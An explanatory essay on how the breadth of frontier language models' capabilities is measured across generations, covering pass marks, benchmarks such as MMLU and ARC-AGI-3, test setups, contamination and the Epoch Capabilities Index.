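# How the breadth of frontier language models' capabilities has changed across generations, and what that means for imitating specific people

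## What breadth means and which generations are compared

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text comes next. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers have released many of these models since 2020. People first used them to continue a passage or translate a sentence, later to answer questions and write short programs, and by late 2026 to carry out technical projects that last for days. Frontier models are the most capable models available at a given date, and a generation is a group of frontier models that developers built in the same period using broadly the same methods.

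Each generation of frontier language models has handled more kinds of task than the one before. How much broader the models have become depends on which tasks are counted and what counts as doing them. A further question is whether broader models make it feasible to build an agent that imitates one particular person, answering and acting as that person would. The agent would need breadth, because an ordinary week in anyone's life includes letters, arithmetic, favours and arguments. But a model might do all of these well without doing them the way that person would.

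### Breadth, depth and average score

Breadth is the share of task types in a stated set on which a model reaches a stated pass mark. Depth is the hardest or longest task of a given type that a model completes at a stated success rate. A chess program has great depth at chess and almost no breadth.

To write breadth as a formula, take $n$ task types. Let $s_i(M)$ be the success rate of model $M$ on type $i$, let $\tau_i$ be the pass mark for that type, and let $w_i$ be the weight that the type carries, with all the weights adding up to 1. Then

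$$B(M) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \mathbf{1}[\, s_i(M) \ge \tau_i \,]$$

where the bracketed term equals 1 if the model reaches the mark and 0 if it falls short. With equal weights, $B$ is just the number of types passed divided by $n$.

The pass mark is what separates breadth from an average. Here are two invented models on five task types, with equal weights and a pass mark of 70%:

| Task type | Model A | Model B |
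|---|---|---|
| Translation | 75% | 99% |
| Summarising | 75% | 98% |
| Writing code | 75% | 60% |
| Spreadsheet work | 75% | 60% |
| Planning a trip | 20% | 97% |
| Average score | 64% | 82.8% |
| Breadth | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Model B's average score is almost 19 points higher than Model A's, but B passes fewer task types because its surplus in translation doesn't raise its spreadsheet score. This ranking depends on the pass mark and the weights. With a pass mark of 50%, B passes everything and A's breadth stays at 0.8. With a pass mark of 80%, A passes nothing. If the mark stays at 70% but trip planning gets half of the total weight and each of the other task types gets an eighth, B has a breadth of 0.75 and A only 0.5. A breadth figure is therefore close to meaningless without its task list, weights and pass mark.

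The choice of pass mark also affects comparisons of real scores. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, its predecessor, on 15 Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary-school students take for college credit and which are graded from 1 to 5. If a 3 counts as a pass, GPT-3.5 passed 10 of the 15 and GPT-4 passed 13, so breadth on this small set rose from 0.67 to 0.87. If only a 5 counts, GPT-3.5 passed 3 and GPT-4 passed 9. Neither model scored above a 2 on either of the English exams, and GPT-4 showed no measurable gain on those two at any pass mark.

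The formula does not include depth, which can change while breadth stays the same. Suppose an update lets model A write programs ten times as long at the same 75% success rate. Its depth in coding has increased a great deal, but its breadth has not changed because it had already passed coding. Conversely, a model that barely passes on easy examples of a new type of task gains breadth but little depth.

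### Levels of AGI and the case for measuring generality

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), is the best-known attempt to separate breadth from performance. It proposed a table for classifying progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The rows are levels of performance. "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, "Competent" at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" (originally "Virtuoso") the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. The two columns are narrow and general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was classed as narrow and superhuman. ChatGPT and its rivals of September 2023 were competent at short essays and simple code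 but only emerging at most other tasks. Because a general system's rating depends on its performance over most tasks, they were rated "Emerging AGI".

This is nearly the definition of breadth given above, with the pass mark set by human percentiles. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list and what proportion a system must pass, though they expected that proportion to be very high, probably short of 100%. The table's two columns are also a coarse scale for breadth, which grows gradually. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) relays this objection from *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), which grades generality in five steps by the number and variety of tasks an agent masters.

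A model's percentile also depends on whom it is compared with. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework for making generality an explicit axis, but finds that the mapping from percentiles to levels needs further specification. OpenAI put GPT-4's bar exam score at about the 90th percentile of test takers. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) recounts a reanalysis by Martinez that put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of those who sat the exam in July, and at the 45th among qualified attorneys. The same model would therefore rate as expert at this task or below competent, depending on the comparison group.

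Because definitions of AGI leave so much unspecified, people can disagree about whether similar systems qualify. Early in 2026, Benjamin Todd reviewed the main definitions in *Do we already have AGI?* and concluded that no system met them, among other reasons because systems were weak at learning from experience and had trouble with projects longer than a couple of days. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that in his opinion AGI had arrived, according to Profile's *OpenAI представила новые модели ИИ GPT-6.2 Astra и GPT-6.2 Sol*. Models had improved a lot in between, and without an agreed list of tasks it is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from that improvement and how much from different uses of the term.

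Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes plotting how each system compares with a human sample on every faculty, instead of giving a single verdict. The paper reports large gaps in the existing tests for attention, learning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and social cognition. The gap in social cognition tests makes it harder to judge an imitation of a person from published scores.

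In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluations should measure generality, meaning doing well across many tasks, instead of intelligence. They point out that models that do better on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that many people treat as a test of intelligence, do not reliably rank higher on LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. They also argue that the concept of intelligence combines the aim of generality with two beliefs that evaluation doesn't need: that some fixed set of tasks can stand in for all the others (stability), and that one real capacity lies behind the scores (realism).

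In their illustration, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first treats handball and badminton as the tasks that matter, and the resulting robot fails at polo. The second looks for "athletic intelligence" but finds no single quantity that serves all three sports. The third simply optimises across the whole range and succeeds. This works as an argument that one can pursue generality without the two beliefs, but it is no evidence that the beliefs are false, since the story stipulates how each robot turns out. Data can address whether one capacity lies behind the scores of real models.

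The mathematics needs some care too. Dhar and colleagues first define generality as expected performance,

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

where $f_M(t)$ is the model's score between 0 and 1 on task $t$, and $Q$ is the distribution from which the tasks come. This is a weighted average with no pass mark, so model B in the table above would be the more general one. They then point out, rightly, that an average cannot be enough: two models with the same mean may differ completely, one failing on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. Their remedy is to plot success against difficulty $h$, which gives a curve $\psi_M(h)$ with mean difficulty $\bar{h}_M$, and to measure how far the curve spreads out. At each difficulty, take the squared distance from $\bar{h}_M$ and multiply it by the success rate there. Adding this up over all difficulties (strictly, integrating it) gives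 the square of the spread $S_M$, and the measure of generality is the reciprocal, $\Gamma_M = 1/S_M$.

$\Gamma_M$ describes how cleanly success gives way to failure as tasks get harder. This is useful to know, but it cannot by itself count the kinds of task a model can do. A small spread gives a large $\Gamma_M$, which is meant to indicate a general model. Yet a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond gets $\Gamma \approx 3.5$, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 2 gets only $\Gamma \approx 1.2$, although it can do everything the first model can and more. Evaluating a model's range is still worthwhile, but the share of task types it passes is a safer measure of how many kinds of task it can do.

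### Five generations

Before 2020 most AI systems did one job. Deep Blue played chess and AlphaGo played Go. Language software had started to share a common base through pre-training, in which a model learns by predicting missing or upcoming fragments of a large body of text, without human labels. But to get strong results on a particular task, developers still had to fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples of that task alone. Each new kind of task therefore needed its own dataset, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) put the usual size at thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples.

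GPT-3, which Brown and colleagues at OpenAI presented, removed much of the need for further training on each task. It was trained in much the same way as GPT-2, but at a much larger scale. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text, compared with 1.5 billion and 40 gigabytes for GPT-2. A user could put an instruction and typically 10 to 100 worked examples into the prompt, and the model would continue the pattern with no further training. On the trivia test TriviaQA, it answered 64.3% of questions correctly from an instruction alone and 71.2% with examples, which beat fine-tuned systems that also worked without looking anything up. It could also translate, unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic, but it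 struggled with some kinds of reading comprehension and with judging whether one sentence follows from another.

With GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 in March 2023, developers added reinforcement learning, in which a model's outputs are scored and the model is adjusted towards those that score well. Here the scores were based on human preferences. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, describe the effect as a shift from showing the model a pattern to telling an assistant what you want. GPT-4 also accepted images, and it did far better than GPT-3.5 on most professional and academic exams. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice questions, on average, before and after reinforcement learning, so the new training does not explain the exam results. The knowledge came from pre-training, and reinforcement learning mostly made it easier to access. Bard, Llama 2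 and the first Gemini belong to the same period.

Reasoning models arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before answering. Performance improved with more of this training and with more time spent thinking on each question. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) treats this thinking time as a second use of computation, alongside training. On AIME, a hard mathematics exam for secondary-school students, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. The gain was uneven across tasks. In blind comparisons, people strongly preferred an early version of o1 for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some tasks in plain language. OpenAI had turned to AIME because two older benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, no longer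 distinguished between frontier models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. It is saturated when the leading models all score near the ceiling, so it can no longer measure further progress.

The models of 2025 and 2026 work as agents, taking many steps towards a goal and running code, searching the web or operating a computer along the way. Afridi and colleagues describe GPT-5 as a fast model and a slower reasoning model, with a router that picks between them. They put GPT-5.4's working context at about a million tokens (text fragments), compared with 2,048 for GPT-3. Changes in training are harder to describe because developers have published less technical detail as the systems have come into wider use.

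The newest of these are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder and coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days to write a prototype operating system that boots on a laptop. A similar team took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check; an earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days. These are mainly gains in depth, since frontier models could already write code and formalise proofs. The improvement in robot control looks more like a gain in breadth. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the model handles physical robots much better than earlier Claude models did, even on tasks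 it was not explicitly trained for. Mowshowitz also thinks that for most everyday purposes Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which is about what one would expect on types of task where earlier models were already well past the pass mark.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as a model for long professional and scientific work, such as valuation workbooks and legal documents, and reports that it scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multistep professional assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard left out nine tasks that had used a fallback model.

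## Choosing the tasks, the pass mark and the test conditions

Measuring breadth requires a list of task types, and there is no natural list. Researchers have mostly taken theirs from psychology, the labour market, or logs of what people type into chatbots.

### Abilities, occupations and everyday use

Google DeepMind's ten faculties are one list of mental abilities. ADeLe, a method of rating which abilities a test question demands, and an AGI score that researchers proposed in 2025 are based on other lists. Such lists are short, and they might apply to tasks nobody has thought of yet, since a new task presumably draws on existing abilities. But people ask chatbots for help with whole tasks, such as a tax return, and a model that does well on separate tests of memory, reading and arithmetic can still get the return wrong. The lists also come from research on people, so their divisions may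 not suit a language model.

Lists of paid work avoid this problem. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database breaks more than 900 occupations down into tasks, and benchmarks such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also draw on paid work. A pass on one of these tasks is easy to interpret, because somebody would have paid for the result. But these lists leave out what people do for free, such as consoling a friend or arguing about whose turn it is to cook, and an imitation of a particular person would need to do much of that too.

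Usage logs cover both paid and unpaid activities, but the weights depend heavily on whose logs they are. Chatterji and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages, while practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Handa and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) matched conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* and put 37.2% of them under computer and mathematical work. The categories aren't quite the same, but programming would get a much larger weight from Anthropic's logs than from OpenAI's. People also stop asking for things that a model does badly, so a task list drawn from logs will tend to leave out the failures and make the model look broad.

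In all three kinds of list, the share of task types a model passes depends on how finely the list divides them. With a pass mark of 70%, model A in the first section's invented example passed four of five task types, including "writing code", and model B passed three but failed that one. Suppose "writing code" is split into four programming languages, and each model scores the same in every language as it did on the original task. A then passes seven types out of eight (0.875) and B three out of eight (0.375). The gap between them has grown from 0.2 to 0.5, although neither model has changed.

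### MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM

The best-known early benchmarks didn't follow any one of these schemes. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, is closer to a school curriculum. It has about 16,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The largest GPT-3 model got 43.9% of them right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4 got 86.4% in 2023, not far below the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for experts.

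MMLU no longer separates frontier models. Fable 5.2 scored 96% on GMMLU, a multilingual relative, according to Mowshowitz's review, up from 94% for the best earlier Claude. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that about 6.5% of the original MMLU questions contain errors, so small differences this close to the top mean little.

For BIG-bench (2022), some 450 authors contributed 204 tasks on subjects from linguistics and physics to chess and social bias. The organisers wanted tasks that seemed beyond the models of the day, so the list sampled what researchers found interesting and expected models to fail, not what people ordinarily do. Suzgun and colleagues then selected 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater, and called the set BIG-Bench Hard. The same paper showed that OpenAI's Codex beat the average rater on 17 of the 23 when the prompt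 encouraged it to reason step by step. By 2025 the leading models had saturated this set too, and Google DeepMind wrote a harder replacement for each task.

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), published by Liang and colleagues at Stanford in 2022, chose its tasks more carefully. They classified possible scenarios by task, type of text and language, chose 16 to start with, and said what they had left out. Besides accuracy, they scored models on calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), toxicity and speed, among other things. Before HELM, the average model in their comparison had results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios. Liang and colleagues raised that to 96% by running 30 models under the same conditions. The original scenarios are now mostly of historical interest, but running every model on the same tasks in the same way is still useful. Stanford's later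 HELM leaderboards use harder tests, including MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU with up to ten answer options.

### The pass mark and the dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. On many tasks, the researchers found that scores stayed near chance as training computation increased, then rose steeply. GPT-3 models, for instance, got almost no short arithmetic problems right until they reached about 13 billion parameters. If abilities really arrive like this, breadth grows in jumps that nobody can predict from smaller models.

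Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, had a duller explanation. Suppose that a task takes $k$ steps, that the model gets each step right with probability $p$ independently of the others, and that a single slip spoils the result. The success rate on the whole task is then

$$S = p^k$$

If a task has ten steps and the model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task $0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$ of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. A 15-point gain in accuracy per step therefore raises the success rate on the whole task by 49 points. On a task with 100 steps, a model with 95% accuracy per step would still almost always fail.

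The pass mark then converts this steep curve into a yes-or-no result. If the mark is 50%, a model passes a ten-step task once its accuracy per step reaches 93.3%. If the mark is 70%, it needs 96.5%. A model with 95% accuracy per step would therefore be counted as having gained this type of task under the first mark but not the second, and the measurer chooses the mark.

When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, instead of whether the whole answer was right, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. On BIG-bench, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the model ranked the correct option first. The researchers also made ordinary image models appear to have emergent abilities by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

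This probably accounts for many of the jumps, though maybe not all. Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact matching could hide gradual progress. But Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tasks models score no better than chance until their error at predicting text falls below a threshold, even with smooth scoring.

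The jump can still matter even if the underlying curve is smooth. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number doesn't reach the intended account, so all-or-nothing scoring is right for someone who wants the money to arrive. The independence assumption matters too. An agent with 80% accuracy per step that notices and repairs half of its mistakes effectively works at 90%, so it finishes the ten-step task 35% of the time instead of 11%. Some of what looks like a new ability in agents may be better error-checking.

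### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the test setup

Even with the task and the pass mark fixed, a model's score depends on the prompts, tools, memory and computing budget it gets. Developers usually call the software part of this setup a harness. In 2026, the setup had an unusually large effect on scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation.

The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark, a collection of 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to work out what each action does by trying it, guess what counts as winning and make a plan. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept the other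 110 private. The private games are harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

The score depends on how quickly the player learns. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model gets

$$S_{\text{level}} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above human efficiency. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many would earn 1%. An unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels also count for more: in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15.

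In March 2026 the frontier models scored between 0.1% (Grok 4.20) and 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). On a set of 55 five-level games, a model would score 0.5% by finishing the first level of about four games at human speed and completing no other levels.

The foundation kept a game in the benchmark if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level, and this is the sense in which it says humans can solve 100% of the games. The baseline for each level comes only from people who completed it. A typical person would therefore score well below 100%, and OpenAI later estimated from the play logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

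ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces of two models that had also scored below 1%. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two into a plan. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout. In another game, Opus cleared the first level in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then applied the same theory to the second level and got stuck.

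These look like failures of understanding, and some surely were, but the test setup also made the results worse. In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two causes. The standard setup threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out afresh from the record of past moves and its own brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted its oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output.

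ARC Prize now reports results on both its standard setup and an adapted one that uses the developer's own memory features. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The November figures below come from Mowshowitz's review of Fable 5.2 and from his *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

| Model | Released | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
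|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | before March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable 5.2 scores almost nine points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup but about two points lower on the adapted one. With a pass mark of 90%, the three latest models in the table all pass this task type on the adapted setup, and none passes on the standard one.

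The columns are easy to mix up. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, with a footnote saying that Astra ran with different settings. On the standard setup, Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol is 55 points, which is still huge for two months, but the launch page's figures make it look like 92. ARC Prize's *Results* page also puts 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in a single column, without naming the setup.

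The right column to use depends on the question. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup because it is the same for every company, and because the foundation thinks a future AGI should manage with only the notes it chooses to keep. That is reasonable for testing models in isolation. But people who build agents let them keep their memory, so the adapted column is a better guide to what an agent can do, including one meant to imitate somebody. ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6 Astra also suggest that memory was the main limit on its score. It scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the standard setup at maximum effort. The best adapted run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

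A setup built for one benchmark can raise a model's score on some of its tasks without helping on others. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a setup that researchers developed while looking at a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. In July 2026, Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had Claude models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan their moves. They reached about 99%, but on the public games, which are easier and for which the foundation had released software that gets 100% by replaying human moves. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, distinguishes setups made for ARC-AGI-3 from general settings that any customer can switch on. By that standard,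 GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% counts, unlike the 100% from replaying human moves.

The result is still a success on one family of tasks. ARC Prize points out that the games are closed-ended and deterministic, unlike most of what people do, and does not treat the result as AGI.

### Training on the test and choosing the tests

A model can also do well because its training data contained something like the test. In the most direct case, the data contained the actual questions. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data and left the benchmark out of its reported results.

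Keeping the questions private prevents that, but it doesn't prevent training on similar questions. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the two predecessors of ARC-AGI-3, the solver infers a rule from a few before-and-after grids. A developer can have a model generate many more puzzles of this type, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, hardly anything in the private set is new to the model. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, on purpose or not. Its evidence is a trace from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the benchmark's own numbering of colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although the prompt never mentioned the numbering or the benchmark's name. This shows that the model knew the format, but it is harder to tell how much that raised its score.

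The same may be happening with ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the benchmark became public, and The Decoder notes that the model's gains on a private puzzle benchmark were narrower. This is consistent with targeted training but doesn't prove it. People judging breadth could mistake a gain on one much-practised type of task for a gain on unfamiliar tasks in general.

The choice of which benchmarks to write creates a less obvious distortion. The foundation describes its series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people, and says that the gap is a moving target. New tests are necessary once models saturate the old ones, but the current benchmarks at any date therefore consist of tasks selected because current models can't do them.

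Suppose there are 100 task types and this year's model passes 80. Somebody builds a benchmark from the other 20, and the model scores zero. Next year's model passes ten of those. The benchmark score rises from 0% to 50%, but breadth rises from 0.80 to at most 0.90. The increase could be smaller, because nobody is retesting the original 80 and the new model may have got worse at a few of them. So a new benchmark like this makes models look narrower than they are when it comes out, and then makes them seem to broaden faster than they do.

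Developers also choose which results to present. Anthropic's chart for Fable 5.2 left out several evaluations, and Mowshowitz observes that the model had often not improved much on them. The results he lists include small declines on two medical benchmarks, from 62% to 60% on HealthBench and from 68% to 64% on PhysicianBench. Anthropic attributed the PhysicianBench drop to noise, which may well be right. A count of task types would still need to include both benchmarks.

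### Outdated models and broken records

Academic studies, by contrast, often make AI look weaker than it is. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models. It measured how far the tested models were behind the best one publicly available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of general capability on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year.

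The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't include test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Careful authors may also use newer models, or the estimated dates may be somewhat late. Either way, the typical paper tested a model behind the frontier, and Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

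The papers also omit most of the details a reader would need about the test setup. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on. Settings that each lower performance slightly can compound, much as errors do in a ten-step task. *Frontier Lag* gives an illustration in which nine settings that each preserve 95% of a model's performance together preserve 63%, and nine that each preserve 90% together preserve 39%. These figures aren't predictions, because real settings interact. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't rerun any of the studies, and some of the reported failures might persist with a newer model.

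Comparisons over several years are also difficult because the tests themselves change. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a score as the joint product of the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompting method, the computing budget, the judge and the date. If several of these change between two scores, the difference can't be credited to the model alone.

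Costa tried to combine the public record for 62 systems and found many gaps. Linking an old version of a test to a new one requires models with scores on both, and very few have them. Among the six with results on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a gain of one percentage point on MMLU went with a gain of about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro, but on a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, the two tests moved almost one for one. The rate of progress across the joined series would therefore depend on the scale used, and six models are far too few to settle which scale is better. The record also relies on very few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results that Costa counted, 52 came from a single programme, run by the evaluation organisation METR. They may all be sound, but they share tasks and methods, so any bias in those would affect all 52.

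### A checklist for comparing two generations

1. Fix the task list, the weights and the pass marks before looking at any scores, and keep the easy tasks that the older model already passes.
2. Compare like with like: the best model of each period, not last year's flagship with this year's budget version.
3. Run both models on the same version of each test. If the version has changed, run a good number of other models on both versions to link them.
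4. Use one common setup for both models, then run each with its developer's recommended settings, and report the two comparisons separately.
5. Write down the exact model, the date, the reasoning effort, the tools, the memory, the number of attempts and the cost.
6. Include private tasks, preferably ones unlike any public example, written after both models finished training.
7. Give partial-credit scores next to the pass/fail results.
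8. Count the task types that the newer model has lost as well as those it has gained.
9. If the pass mark refers to people, say which people, and whether the figure includes those who gave up.

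## Putting generations on one scale

A checklist like this works when the same tests can usefully measure both models, which isn't the case for GPT-3 and GPT-5. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that most benchmarks on which GPT-3 got a non-trivial score were near their ceiling before GPT-5 came out. Hard modern tests don't help either, because GPT-3 and a much worse model would both score about zero on a test like FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

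The models in between make a comparison possible. If some of them have taken both an old test and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a statistical model. Epoch AI uses that model to calculate the ECI, the scale on which Gringras and Salahshoor measured the lag in academic studies. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the Rosetta Stone paper and employs two of its five authors, but the index belongs to Epoch AI.

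### Ability, difficulty and slope

Each model $m$ has one number for its ability, $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ has two, a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Calculating a model's predicted score means subtracting the difficulty from the model's ability, multiplying by the slope, and applying the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

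Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, which tests models on writing code to solve unusual machine-learning problems, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, the original set of grid puzzles. A model with an ability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and one with an ability of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of ability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

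The formula comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who had sat different exams. On an exam, each item is a single question, but Ho and colleagues had to treat a whole benchmark as one item because many published results give only the average score.

A computer searches for the combination of abilities, difficulties and slopes that comes closest to reproducing the observed scores. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledges that this is circular, because a model counts as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. The circularity is harmless as long as enough models have scores on several benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with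 three scores or fewer.

### An example with three models and two tests

Take three invented models and two tests, and assume for now that the tests have the same slope. Model A is old and took only the old test. Model C is new and took only the new test. Model B took both.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | – |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | – | 73% |

It helps to turn the formula round. If $s$ is the score, then

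$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = \alpha_b (C_m - D_b)$$

The left-hand side, called the log-odds, is 0 for a score of 50%, about 1 for 73%, about −1 for 27% and about 2 for 88%. So B is 2 units of log-odds above A on the old test, and C is 2 units above B on the new one. Because the slopes are equal, C must be as far above B as B is above A, even though A and C have no test in common.

These scores still don't determine how many points apart the models are, or where the scale starts. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. So would doubling every ability and difficulty and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes two values by choice, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If B and C take those values, A comes out at 110. The old test then has a difficulty of 110, the new test has a difficulty of 140, and the slope is 0.1.

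If the new test is twice as steep as the old one, instead of equally steep, the same four scores put A at 90. This doubles the gap between A and B. One more model with scores on both tests would give us the ratio of the slopes, because we could compare its distance from B on each test. Overlap between tests is therefore valuable, and the six models that Costa found with scores on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro linked those tests only weakly.

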